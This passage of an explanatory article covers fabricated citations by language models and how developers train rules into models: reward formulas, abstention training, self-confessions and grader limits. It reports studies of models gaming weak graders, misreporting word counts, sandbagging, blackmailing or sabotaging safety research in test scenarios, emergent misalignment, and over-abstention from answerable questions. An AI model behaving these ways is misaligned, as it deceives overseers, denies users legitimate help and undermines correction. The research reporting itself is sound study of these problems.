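Researchers have had the same problem. On 14 May 2026, GPTZero reports, Thomas Dietterich announced a one-year ban from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, for authors who submit unchecked AI-generated content, including invented references. Dietterich chairs arXiv's computer science section. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to arXiv's scientific director, quoted by CERN Courier (2026). Under the policy, authors are responsible for checking their submissions, whatever tool they used.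 In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale.

Audits of published papers suggest that fabricated references are rare but increasing. According to College Help Guide, an advice site for students, one audit found at least one fabricated reference in about one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The site calls this a twelvefold rise, but its figures give about tenfold. The audit figures are second-hand and should be treated with caution.

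Even at the highest of these rates, more than 99.6% of papers have no detected fabrication, while the models in the study by Topaz and colleagues fabricated more than half of the references they were asked for. The comparison favors humans because the models had to work from memory. Most authors presumably copy references from papers or databases, and co-authors and reviewers catch some of the remaining errors. A researcher who had to recall thirty references from memory would probably get many wrong too. Much of the human advantage therefore comes from looking things up and being checked by others, which a developer can partly reproduce with tools.

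### Whether a model can notice its own violation

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues questioned models again to test whether they could recognise references they had invented. They asked six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, or 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as invented if an exact search with Bing found nothing. The share of invented titles ranged from 46.8% for GPT-4 to 76.7% for a mid-sized version of Meta's Llama 2.

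They then questioned each model in two ways, without a search engine. In the direct method, they asked whether the work existed, ten times for each of three wordings, and used the share of "yes" answers as a score. In the indirect method, they asked who had written the work in three separate sessions, then had the same model estimate how much the author lists overlapped. They reasoned that a model should name the same authors each time if it has learned about a real paper, but has to guess them afresh if it has invented the title.

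Both methods worked fairly well for GPT-4. The probability that a real title would score higher than an invented one was 0.878 for the indirect method and 0.887 for the best direct question. The indirect method did better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two methods worked best for every model. Neither method worked well on the smaller Llama 2 models or GPT-3.

The indirect method fails when one wrong guess is much more likely than the others. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, in all three sessions, attributed it to the people who wrote a real book, *Introduction to Operations Research*. Agrawal and colleagues called their methods only partially reliable and too expensive for practical use, and noted that a publication index would detect invented references more accurately. The models they tested are long out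 of date, but Naser found a similar pattern when prompting newer ones repeatedly.

In these tests, the models only answered questions. A program designed by Agrawal and colleagues chose the questions, repeated them and compared the answers. So the models contained the information, but detecting invented sources depended on the program.

In work published in late 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its own violations in a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the requirements the answer should have met, states whether it met each one, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a violation does not lower that reward. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used this procedure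 25% of the time and ordinary task training the rest of the time.

Barak and colleagues explain why a model that learns to cheat on tasks might not learn to cheat in its confessions. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training will then reinforce the trick. A false confession might also fool its grader half the time, but an honest one is easy to write and easy to confirm, since it points to the fault. Honest confessions will get more reward as long as the grader confirms them more than half the time.

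In one experiment, OpenAI used the same weak grader, which was bad at counting words, to grade both answers and confessions. During training, the model learned to exploit the grader's weaknesses, for example by giving false word counts in the letter, and the grader became worse at spotting non-compliant answers. Meanwhile, the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a breakdown of the results across five tests for hallucination:

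| | Confessed to hallucinating | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contained a hallucination | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Answer contained none | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These shares add up to 95.3%, and the article does not explain the rest. On these figures, the model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. However, more than a fifth of its confessions were about answers without hallucinations, so a reader who discarded every answer with a confession would lose some good ones.

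Quartz reports that, overall, OpenAI's model failed to confess 4.4% of the time when it broke the rules. This is hard to reconcile with the DeepLearning.AI article, which reports that the model confessed to less than half of its violations in one of the twelve evaluations. That evaluation alone would add more than 4 percentage points to a simple average. The 4.4% may instead be a share of all answers, like the 2.9% in the table, in which case the model failed to confess to more than 4.4% of its violations.

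In a later analysis, OpenAI compared the model's confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to identify the misbehaviour as a failure to meet a requirement and less likely to say it was unsure. The results varied between tests, and they appeared to get worse in one that checked whether the model deliberately did badly to avoid a stated consequence.

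Confessions are probably least reliable for the kind of mistake that produces many invented references. Barak and colleagues found that the model was more likely to miss a violation caused by confusion than one it had committed intentionally. If nothing in the model's computation distinguishes an invented reference from a remembered one, the confession will list the rule as satisfied. The hallucination tests also did not specifically measure invented references, and the model's many false confessions suggest that it may have been admitting to errors too readily.

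The confession also comes after the answer. Quartz quotes OpenAI as saying that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it". A librarian who notices that she is making up a source can stop writing, but a model's confession protects the reader from an invented reference only if the deployer shows the confession or uses it to withhold the answer.

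## Training a rule into a model

A developer who wants a model never to invent references, even when nobody states the rule, has to change the model's weights. Training can do this, but the model learns only from the scores its answers get, so the result depends on whether anyone can score those answers correctly.

### From a written rule to changed weights

To train a rule into a model, developers first write the rule precisely enough to judge answers by it. They have the model answer a large set of prompts, and people or programs score each answer against the rule. Training software then adjusts the model's weights slightly, making answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less probable. The answering, scoring and adjusting then repeat with the changed model. The model may never receive the text of the rule.

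Researchers call this reinforcement learning, and they call the score a reward. The software tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer the model writes to it, and r(x, y) is the reward for that answer. π_θ is the model with its current weights θ, or more exactly the probabilities it gives to possible answers, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The other half of the formula keeps the model close to a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the same model before this training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.001 to 0.05 as typical values for β.

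Averaging over every possible answer is impossible, so training uses a sample of answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

Suppose a model writes four answers to the request for evidence on tiredness among nurses. In three it invents a reference, and each of these scores −1. In the fourth it admits that it has no source, which scores 0. The average is −0.75, so the honest answer is 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. The update makes the honest answer more probable and the other three less probable, in proportion to those numbers.

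If all four answers invent a reference, they all score −1. None is better than the average, so the reward doesn't change the model. This kind of training can only strengthen something the model already does sometimes, which matters in several of the experiments below.

### Turning the rule into a number

Traditionally, human annotators score a chat assistant's answers by ranking them during post-training, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A written rule enters this process through the annotators' instructions.

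Training on annotators' preferences works badly for "do not invent sources". An annotator can't tell a real reference from a false one without looking it up, and comparing two answers with ten references each would take twenty searches. In *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student project at Stanford University, Goyal argues that annotators don't reliably catch fabricated references because of this. Careful annotators would solve only part of the problem, because the reward model trained on their choices normally receives only the text of the answer. It can learn what real references look like, but not whether a particular paper exists.

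In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a model does much of the judging, using written principles. Anthropic explains that in the first phase the model learns to criticise and revise its own answers using the principles, and the revised answers become training examples. In the second phase, according to the data-education organisation TDWI (2026), the model writes pairs of answers and a separate model judges which one fits the principles better. Those judgements replace the human annotators' choices.

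Anthropic developed the method largely to make answers less harmful, and a judge can usually recognise a harmful answer from its text. An invented reference is harder to recognise this way. A model that criticises its own draft might remove references it has doubts about, since models can partly recognise their own inventions. But the judge has only its own memory to check references against, so it may approve a convincing invention and mark down a real but obscure paper.

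In Rule-Based Rewards (2024), OpenAI split the desired behaviour into small statements that a grading model can mark as true or false. For refusals, these included "the answer contains a brief apology" and "the answer is judgemental". OpenAI then added a weighted sum of the results to the ordinary reward for helpfulness. A developer could write similar statements for citations, such as "each reference has an author, a title and a year" or "the answer admits when it has no source". The developer could also add "every reference exists", but the grader would need a catalogue to check it.

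Adding the scores also lets an answer make up for breaking the rule by being good in other ways. Suppose, for illustration, that avoiding invented references earns 1 point and helpfulness earns between 0 and 3. An answer with an invented source and a helpfulness of 2.5 then beats an honest "I cannot verify a source" with a helpfulness of 1, by 2.5 points to 2. A developer who wants a rule rather than a preference has to make the penalty larger than anything an answer could gain by breaking the rule.

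Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 for its reasoning models, teaches the model the text of the rules. Developers put the relevant rules in the prompt and have a model write out reasoning that refers to them, followed by an answer. A judge model that also has the rules selects the good examples. The developers then remove the rules from the prompts and train on the selected examples, so that the model learns to recall and apply the rules unprompted. Next they use reinforcement learning, in which a judge that has the rules scores the answers. A model trained this way could remind itself not to invent sources and question each reference before using it, but the training would not teach it which papers exist.

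Anthropic still trains its models on a written document, but uses it in more ways than in 2022. The current version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), sets out in detail the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. According to Anthropic, Claude models use it to produce training data, including conversations where the document might be relevant, answers in line with it and rankings of possible answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) notes that earlier versions listed standalone rules, while this one explains the reasons behind its principles to help Claude handle new situations.

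Experiments at Anthropic support explaining the reasons for good behavior when training a model. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague, and it did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in similar scenarios reduced this only to 15%. When the answers in the examples also explained why the model was behaving that way, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, reduced it to about 1%. None of these scenarios tested citations, so it is unclear whether explaining in training why invented references do harm would lead a model to invent fewer of them.

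Kutasov and colleagues also taught models the content of the constitution, either through documents or through chats in which the assistant answered questions about it. The documents worked better. Their explanation is that a model trained on chats full of facts it didn't know could learn that the assistant makes things up. If so, example answers that cite sources the model doesn't know may teach it to invent sources, even when every source in the examples is real.

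### Examples of not knowing

Developers can also train on examples where the right answer is "I don't know", but these have to be questions the particular model can't answer. R-Tuning, a method from 2024, tests the model on questions with known answers and, where the model is wrong, replaces the correct answer with an admission of ignorance.

Wei and colleagues used a version of this as a baseline. They had the model answer each training question 256 times and relabelled the question only if every answer was wrong. This is a generous test of knowledge. A question the model gets right 1% of the time would still count as known about 92% of the time, because the chance of 256 wrong answers in a row is 0.99^256, or about 8%. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) warns that this kind of training can make models too cautious or leave them too ready to answer.

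Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, in *HypoTermInstruct*, asked about things that don't exist, so they didn't need to find out what each model knows. Their dataset has 31,487 answers to 11,151 questions about made-up terms, which they checked were not in use. They fine-tuned two small models, from Meta and Google, in 400 runs, and in half of those runs they replaced some of the ordinary examples with theirs. Scores on a test with made-up terms rose by between 1.4% and 26.5%, depending on the comparison. A measure of general factual accuracy rose by only about half a percent, and scores on a broad knowledge exam fell by about 0.3%. Recognising a made-up term resembles recognising a paper that doesn't exist, but much less of the improvement carried over to other factual writing.

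Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, worked at the level of single tokens. They added a new token to the vocabulary that means "I don't know" and continued training the model on ordinary text. Normally, the training target at each position gives 100% to the token that actually came next. Cohen and colleagues moved a share λ of the target to the new token whenever the model's top prediction was wrong:

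λ = ½ × (1 − probability of the correct token ÷ highest probability of any token)

If the model assigns a probability of 20% to the correct token and 40% to its most likely wrong token, λ is 0.25, so the target becomes 75% for the correct token and 25% for "I don't know". If the correct token is the most likely, λ is zero. The factor ½ keeps the target for "I don't know" from exceeding the target for the correct token. Without this factor and a further penalty for using "I don't know" when the model was right, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on "I don't know" everywhere.

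Mistral-7B, a mid-sized open model, was tested on several sets of factual questions. On PopQA, which includes many obscure people and things, the original model answered every question and got 35.5% right. After the training, it answered only about a quarter of the questions and got 78.1% of those right, so its correct answers fell to 20.5% of all questions. On TriviaQA, its accuracy when it answered rose from 52.0% to 72.5%, and its total number of correct answers did not fall. The training thus lost many more correct answers where the model knew less, which is also where it invents most references.

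### Rewarding abstention over error

Wei and colleagues trained models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they also trained models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The table shows average results over four sets of questions for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which had no documents to consult. The rest of the answers were abstentions.

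| Training | Qwen wrong | Qwen right | Llama wrong | Llama right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 22.7% | 53.1% | 32.1% |
| RLHF | 62.5% | 21.8% | 57.8% | 20.7% |
| R-Tuning | 11.3% | 9.8% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| +1 right, −1 otherwise | 70.6% | 28.6% | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| +1 right, 0 "I don't know", −1 wrong | 12.9% | 18.6% | 20.5% | 31.0% |

Models trained with a reward that gave no credit for abstaining learned to answer nearly everything, so they gave more right answers and more wrong ones. R-Tuning removed many errors but also a third or more of the correct answers. The three-way reward did best in this comparison, since Llama lost only about one percentage point of correct answers while its wrong answers fell by more than half.

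Even so, about 40% of the answers that both models still gave were wrong. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the average reward for answering is positive whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so this error rate is consistent with the reward. A rule against invented references would need a much higher threshold.

*TIAR* sets the reward for "I don't know" separately for each question. It is +1 if all the model's attempts fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a similar reward for models that search the web, based on how often the model could answer the question before this training. It lowers the reward if the model starts refusing too much and raises it if the model refuses too little.

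*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. A model could get full marks by always saying that it was unsure, but after the training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the PopQA questions and 27.5% of a set of difficult science questions. The paper's explanation is that the model can raise its reward with the least change by keeping the answers it is confident about and expressing uncertainty about the rest.

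Sometimes the opposite happens and a model never learns to abstain. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train IBM's small Granite model on mathematics problems, telling it to answer "I don't know" if it wasn't certain. It gave that answer 0.03% of the time before training and never afterwards. Almost none of the answers sampled during training were abstentions, so there was little to reinforce. The researchers then tried training the model on examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know" before applying reinforcement learning. This time it declined 39% of the problems. Its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and its right answers from 46% to 35%.

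### What abstention costs

Jha and colleagues also varied the reward for "I don't know" on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. With a reward of r for abstaining, answering has the higher expected reward only if the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. Each cell gives the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

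| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

In the first row, neither model declined. This makes sense because each question has four possible answers, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time and declining never scores higher than guessing on average. In the last row, Granite refused every question, although it had answered 46.8% correctly before the training.

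Qwen3 did better. Before the training, when it had the option to decline, it got 65.4% of questions right and 27.3% wrong. Training with a reward of 0.3 for declining cut its wrong answers by 17 percentage points, but also cut its right answers by about 17 points. A user who considers a wrong answer exactly as bad as a right one is good would have gained nothing, while a user with a strict rule against errors would have gained a lot. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

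*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer with the help of retrieved documents, tested three models trained for abstention on the same 1,000 questions as a range of other models. One of the three was Abstain-R1, a small model with 3 billion parameters, trained to decline unanswerable questions and state what information was missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that the model competes with much larger ones at this task, and that general models don't reliably get better at it as they grow. In *DeclineCraft*, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Abstain-R1's rate of correct abstention, 87.7%, while attempting more questions (78.7% against 73.1%). *DeclineCraft* concludes that training for abstention changes the balance models strike between answering and abstaining but doesn't improve the trade-off itself.

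Declining an answerable question is right if the model would have got it wrong, but models also decline questions they would have got right. A model from *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) says "I don't know" to very hard mathematics problems that do have an answer, which a benchmark that only separates answerable from unanswerable questions would mark as a fault. *DeclineCraft* tested other models on 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B, another model trained to abstain, had declined. The other models got 65.7% right on average, close to their 68.5% on all answerable questions, so the declined questions were hardly harder than the rest. The model that Trust-Align 3B started from had got 43.2% of the declined questions right, so the training removed about 170 correct answers. The same calculation gives about 210 for the version with 7 billion parameters.

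Sometimes training makes a model refuse too much. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" under the +1, 0 and −1 reward. Early in training, many groups of sampled answers contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always scores best in those groups. Soon the model only abstains, and learning stops because every answer in a group scores the same.

Che and colleagues analysed this mathematically for rewards of +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A rational test-taker would answer whenever the chance of being right exceeded λ/(1 + λ), which is Kalai and colleagues' threshold written in terms of the penalty. But training changes weights that all the questions share, so if answering everything would lose points on average, the first updates can make the model less likely to answer any question, including those it knows the answer to.

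The KL term should pull the model back, but its effect weakens along with the reward's. If p is the probability that the model answers, both effects are multiplied by p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.001. Once the model hardly ever answers, almost nothing pushes it to start again. Meanwhile, its average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so a developer watching the reward would see steady improvement.

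Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions. On 500 separate questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates, in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, as a control, the median stayed at 1.000. A larger model stopped answering just as quickly, but after about 6,000 updates it started answering most of the questions again.

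Che and colleagues chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points, and the first token alone determined whether their models answered or refused. Ordinary refusals may behave differently. The models that Wei and colleagues trained did not collapse, perhaps because their training questions were easier. Citing from memory may well lose points, though. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, the models invented a reference more often than they named a real paper, so even a penalty of 1 would make citing lose points on average.

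Raising the penalty also does not necessarily make a model more careful. Suppose GRPO draws eight answers, of which seven abstain and one is wrong. After it divides by the standard deviation, the wrong answer gets −2.65 whether the penalty was 1 point or 599. When answers are rare, the size of the penalty cancels out, and the confidence threshold for answering returns to 50%. A list of 30 references would call for a penalty of 599 points, which could therefore have no more effect than a penalty of 1.

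Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question during training and give a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward has one part for a correct answer and another for an accurate confidence. The second part is 1 minus the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99 if the answer is right and 0.19 if it is wrong. The deployer then withholds any answer below a chosen confidence. With this method, the 1.5B model went from answering 47% of questions to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A deployer could set the threshold for references at 99.8% without retraining the model, but the experiments don't show that the confidence is accurate at that level. Che and colleagues computed the confidence from the model's activations, so they did not test whether a model can state it in words.

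### Rewarding references that a program can find

All of these rewards need someone to know the right answer. For references, a program can look up whether a work exists, and Goyal trained a model on the result.

The program extracts the references from an answer and searches for them in Crossref and OpenAlex, two large indexes of publications. It accepts a reference if the title, authors, year and journal match a record closely enough. The reward for an answer with N references is:

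R = (real references − 2 × invented references) ÷ N − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

Goyal trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on 1,479 questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each. An answer with no references gets −1, so that the model can't avoid a penalty by citing nothing.

The share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%. The model gave about as many references as before (7.7 per answer instead of 7.2), and the number of real ones rose from 168 to 287. The share of answers in which every reference was invented fell from 39% to 28%. The best result came after 750 updates, and by the end of training the share of invented references had risen to 79.7%. A 70-billion-parameter model from the same family, without this training, invented 68.5% of its references, so using a larger model helped more than the training did.

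The model also changed how it cited. The share of its references with a DOI, the identifier that links to a publication, fell from 54% to 14%. The program gives a low score to a DOI that leads to a different paper, so leaving the DOI out is safer. Goyal counts the drop as more careful citing, but it also makes references harder to look up. The model also favoured famous sources more, and its mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89.

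The trained model sometimes cited papers that were off topic. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model had cited a study on that question, but the trained model cited better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The reward depends only on whether a cited work exists, so a famous paper on the wrong question scores as well as a relevant one.

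An answer that cites nothing scores −1, which was a weaker deterrent than Goyal intended. If every sentence has a citation and a share v of the references is real, the answer scores 3v − 2, which is above −1 only if v is more than a third. An answer with two real references out of eight, for example, scores −1.25. Even the best version of the model averaged −1.31, so it would have scored higher by never citing anything. It probably kept citing because it hardly ever wrote an answer without references to begin with, so training had almost no such answers to reinforce.

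The program's accuracy also limits how strict the reward can be. In a check of 47 references, it accepted no false ones but rejected about 7.7% of the real ones, such as conference papers and works with short titles. At that rate, a real reference earns 0.923 − 0.077 × penalty on average, which is negative for any penalty above 12. Under the 599-point penalty that the strict rule would need, a model would score highest by never citing anything, even if it never invented a reference. A strict reward therefore needs a program that makes almost no mistakes, and Goyal's sample is too small to show how often this one accepts a false reference. The study also had only one training run per setting.

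Other projects have trained models to search before citing. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper that a passage in a published article cites. The model can only choose a paper that it has retrieved through the Semantic Scholar index, so it can't name one that doesn't exist. Training also teaches it to choose relevant papers. It is rewarded for choosing the paper that the article cited, even though another might have supported the passage just as well.

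*DR Tulu* (2025), a system for writing long research reports, uses separate rewards for citation format and support. The format reward is the share of citations that point to a text the model actually retrieved. For support, a judge model rates each claim as fully, partly or not supported by the cited text. The support reward covers the fault that Goyal's reward missed, but it again depends on a model's judgement. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives support a weight of 0.6 and format 0.4. If a developer applied those weights to the two scores in *DR Tulu*, one made-up citation among ten would lower the total by 0.04 points through the format score. The report would probably lose some points for support as well, but slightly better support for its other claims could make up the loss.

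## Why the trained behaviour can differ from the rule

Goyal's reward was about as direct as a citation rule can be, but the trained model also stopped giving most identifiers and cited famous journals more often, which nobody had asked for. Training reinforces particular answers, and many behaviours can produce the same answers. The behaviour a model learns therefore also depends on its earlier training and on small details of the examples.

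### Four behaviours with the same score

Suppose a developer trains a model on questions about well-studied subjects. A program looks up every journal article the model cites and takes off a point for each one it can't find. It can't check books or unpublished reports, so it ignores them. The developer wants the model to learn "cite only real works". But a model would also lose no points if it cited only famous works, cited as little as possible, or cited whatever the program can't check, real or not.

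The training answers don't show which of these the model has learned. The table lists what each kind of model would probably do in three situations that the training did not cover.

| What the model learned | It knows one obscure paper on the subject, and there are no others | The user wants ten references on a famous subject | Most of the literature is in books and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite only real works | Cites the obscure paper | Gives ten real works | Cites real books and reports |
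| Cite only famous works | Cites a famous paper on something else, or nothing | Gives ten real works | Cites a few classic books |
| Cite less | Probably cites nothing | Gives two or three real works | Cites one book, or nothing |
| Cite what the grader cannot check | May cite an invented report | Mixes real articles with invented reports | Cites invented books and reports |

Asking about an obscure subject distinguishes a model that learned the intended rule from one that learned to prefer famous works. Asking for ten references exposes a model that has only learned to cite less. Asking for books and reports exposes a model that exploits the gap in the checking, but only if someone looks up the references by hand. A developer who tests this last model with the same checking program used in training will find no fault in any of the three situations.

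A model that follows the intended rule but remembers only famous papers will cite only famous papers. A model that has learned to cite only famous papers will behave the same way. To tell the two apart, the developer has to test the model on an obscure paper that it demonstrably knows, for example one it describes correctly every time someone asks about it.

A real model may also learn a mixture of behaviours. Goyal's model turned to famous journals, which looks like a preference for famous works, and left out identifiers, which looks like a way of avoiding the check.

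A model can tie what it learns to details of its training examples, such as the assistant's name. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would sabotage research in a fictional scenario, and found that it did so significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Examples in which an assistant called Claude behaves well fit both "AI systems behave well" and "Claude behaves well". Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations its safety training doesn't cover, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes a lot of science fiction about AI. A model asked for references in such a situation would presumably write whatever reference is most probable.

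### Identical examples, opposite lessons

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) created this kind of ambiguity on purpose in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models chose which of five ships to send on a trade route in an invented world. A model could follow the rules of a charter or maximise profit by taking the cheapest offer.

Baines and colleagues first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both groups then trained on the same 8,192 example decisions, in which the two motives led to choosing the same ship. The researchers then tested the models on cases where the motives led to different ships. GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model, made the charter's choice 90% of the time after the charter documents and the profitable choice 92% of the time after the profit documents. Because the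 example decisions were the same, the earlier documents must have determined which motive the model learned from those decisions.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with decisions that clearly favoured the opposite motive. The model that had read about the charter now followed it only 13% of the time, and the model that had read about profit chose profit only 46% of the time. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, so only these 164 could distinguish between them.

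For a citation rule, the informative training examples are those about obscure works, which graders are also most likely to misjudge. Goyal's program, for instance, rejected some real conference papers. Each such mistake trains the model slightly towards citing famous works.

Asking the model about its rules would not have revealed the problem. In ordinary conversation, the charter model trained with the 2% of conflicting examples knew the charter and endorsed it about as much as the one trained without them. In a reinforcement learning version of the experiment, a model that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper ship anyway.

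Explaining a rule without demonstrating it also had a limited effect. In another experiment, the example decisions covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. The models learned those five completely. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had read about the charter and 19% if it had not. A mid-sized Google model followed them 37% and 26% of the time, respectively. The benefit was even smaller when the documents described the two clauses without examples of anyone applying them. A model that has seen "do not invent sources" demonstrated only for journal articles may therefore apply it poorly to court cases or statistics, even if its training documents explain that the rule covers them.

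The experiments used mostly supervised examples, and their post-training programme was much smaller than a commercial developer's. Baines and colleagues say their methods may not represent current practice at the leading companies.

### Narrow training that spreads

A model can also learn something much broader than its examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, that is, trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

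Betley and colleagues then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

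Another model was trained on the same insecure code, but with requests in which the user asked for it for a computer security class. That model hardly ever gave misaligned answers. The difference suggests that the model learns from what the examples imply about the assistant, as well as from the code. Code with hidden flaws fits both "write insecure code" and "be an assistant that harms its users".

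Later work has produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on incorrect advice, cheating on harmless tasks and even odd tastes in music and art. The size of the effect varies a great deal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites two weaker replications. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly the largest ones. Dickson found misalignment in well under 1% of answers, though this was about ten times the rate before fine-tuning. In the same study, the educational version of the insecure code also raised the rate.

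Part of the disagreement comes from measurement, because the measured rate of misalignment depends on the questions, the model that grades the answers and the score that counts as misaligned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*) therefore used the same 3,202 test items on eight open models, each fine-tuned on thirteen different datasets. They excluded items from the same subject area as the training. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers, and the controls hardly changed.

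One study measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery and hallucination, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of these behaviours could differ widely in which ones had become worse. For hallucination, it left refusals out of the count so that a model could not improve its score just by declining to answer.

It seems hard to train the narrow behaviour without the broad one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong case of a model that learned the examples equally well but stayed better aligned in general.

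The insecure-code experiments used examples that researchers had written to be bad. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the effect could arise in ordinary training. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

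At the same point in training, the model also became worse on every measure of misalignment, although nobody had trained it on any of them. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. After further training on ordinary chat requests, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own. That training was evidently consistent with both "behave well" and "behave well in chat", and the model learned the narrower one.

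Cheating doesn't always spread in this way. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. Its cheating rate on one set of test tasks rose from 3% to 38%, but it took harmful actions only slightly more often in an unrelated test and almost never gave the extreme answers that Betley and colleagues saw. This may be because gpt-oss-20b, unlike the model in the Anthropic study, had already been through its developer's full post-training when the cheating began.

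A grader that accepts convincing but invented references rewards a small deception each time. The model might learn only how to write impressive reference lists, or it might learn that misleading the reader is acceptable. The studies of insecure code and cheating suggest that the second outcome is possible, but they don't show how likely it is for references.

### One sentence added during training

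If a model generalises from what its training examples imply, a developer can try to change what they imply without changing the examples. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inoculation Prompting* by adding to the training prompts a sentence that openly asks for the unwanted behaviour. The developer removes the sentence before anyone uses the model.

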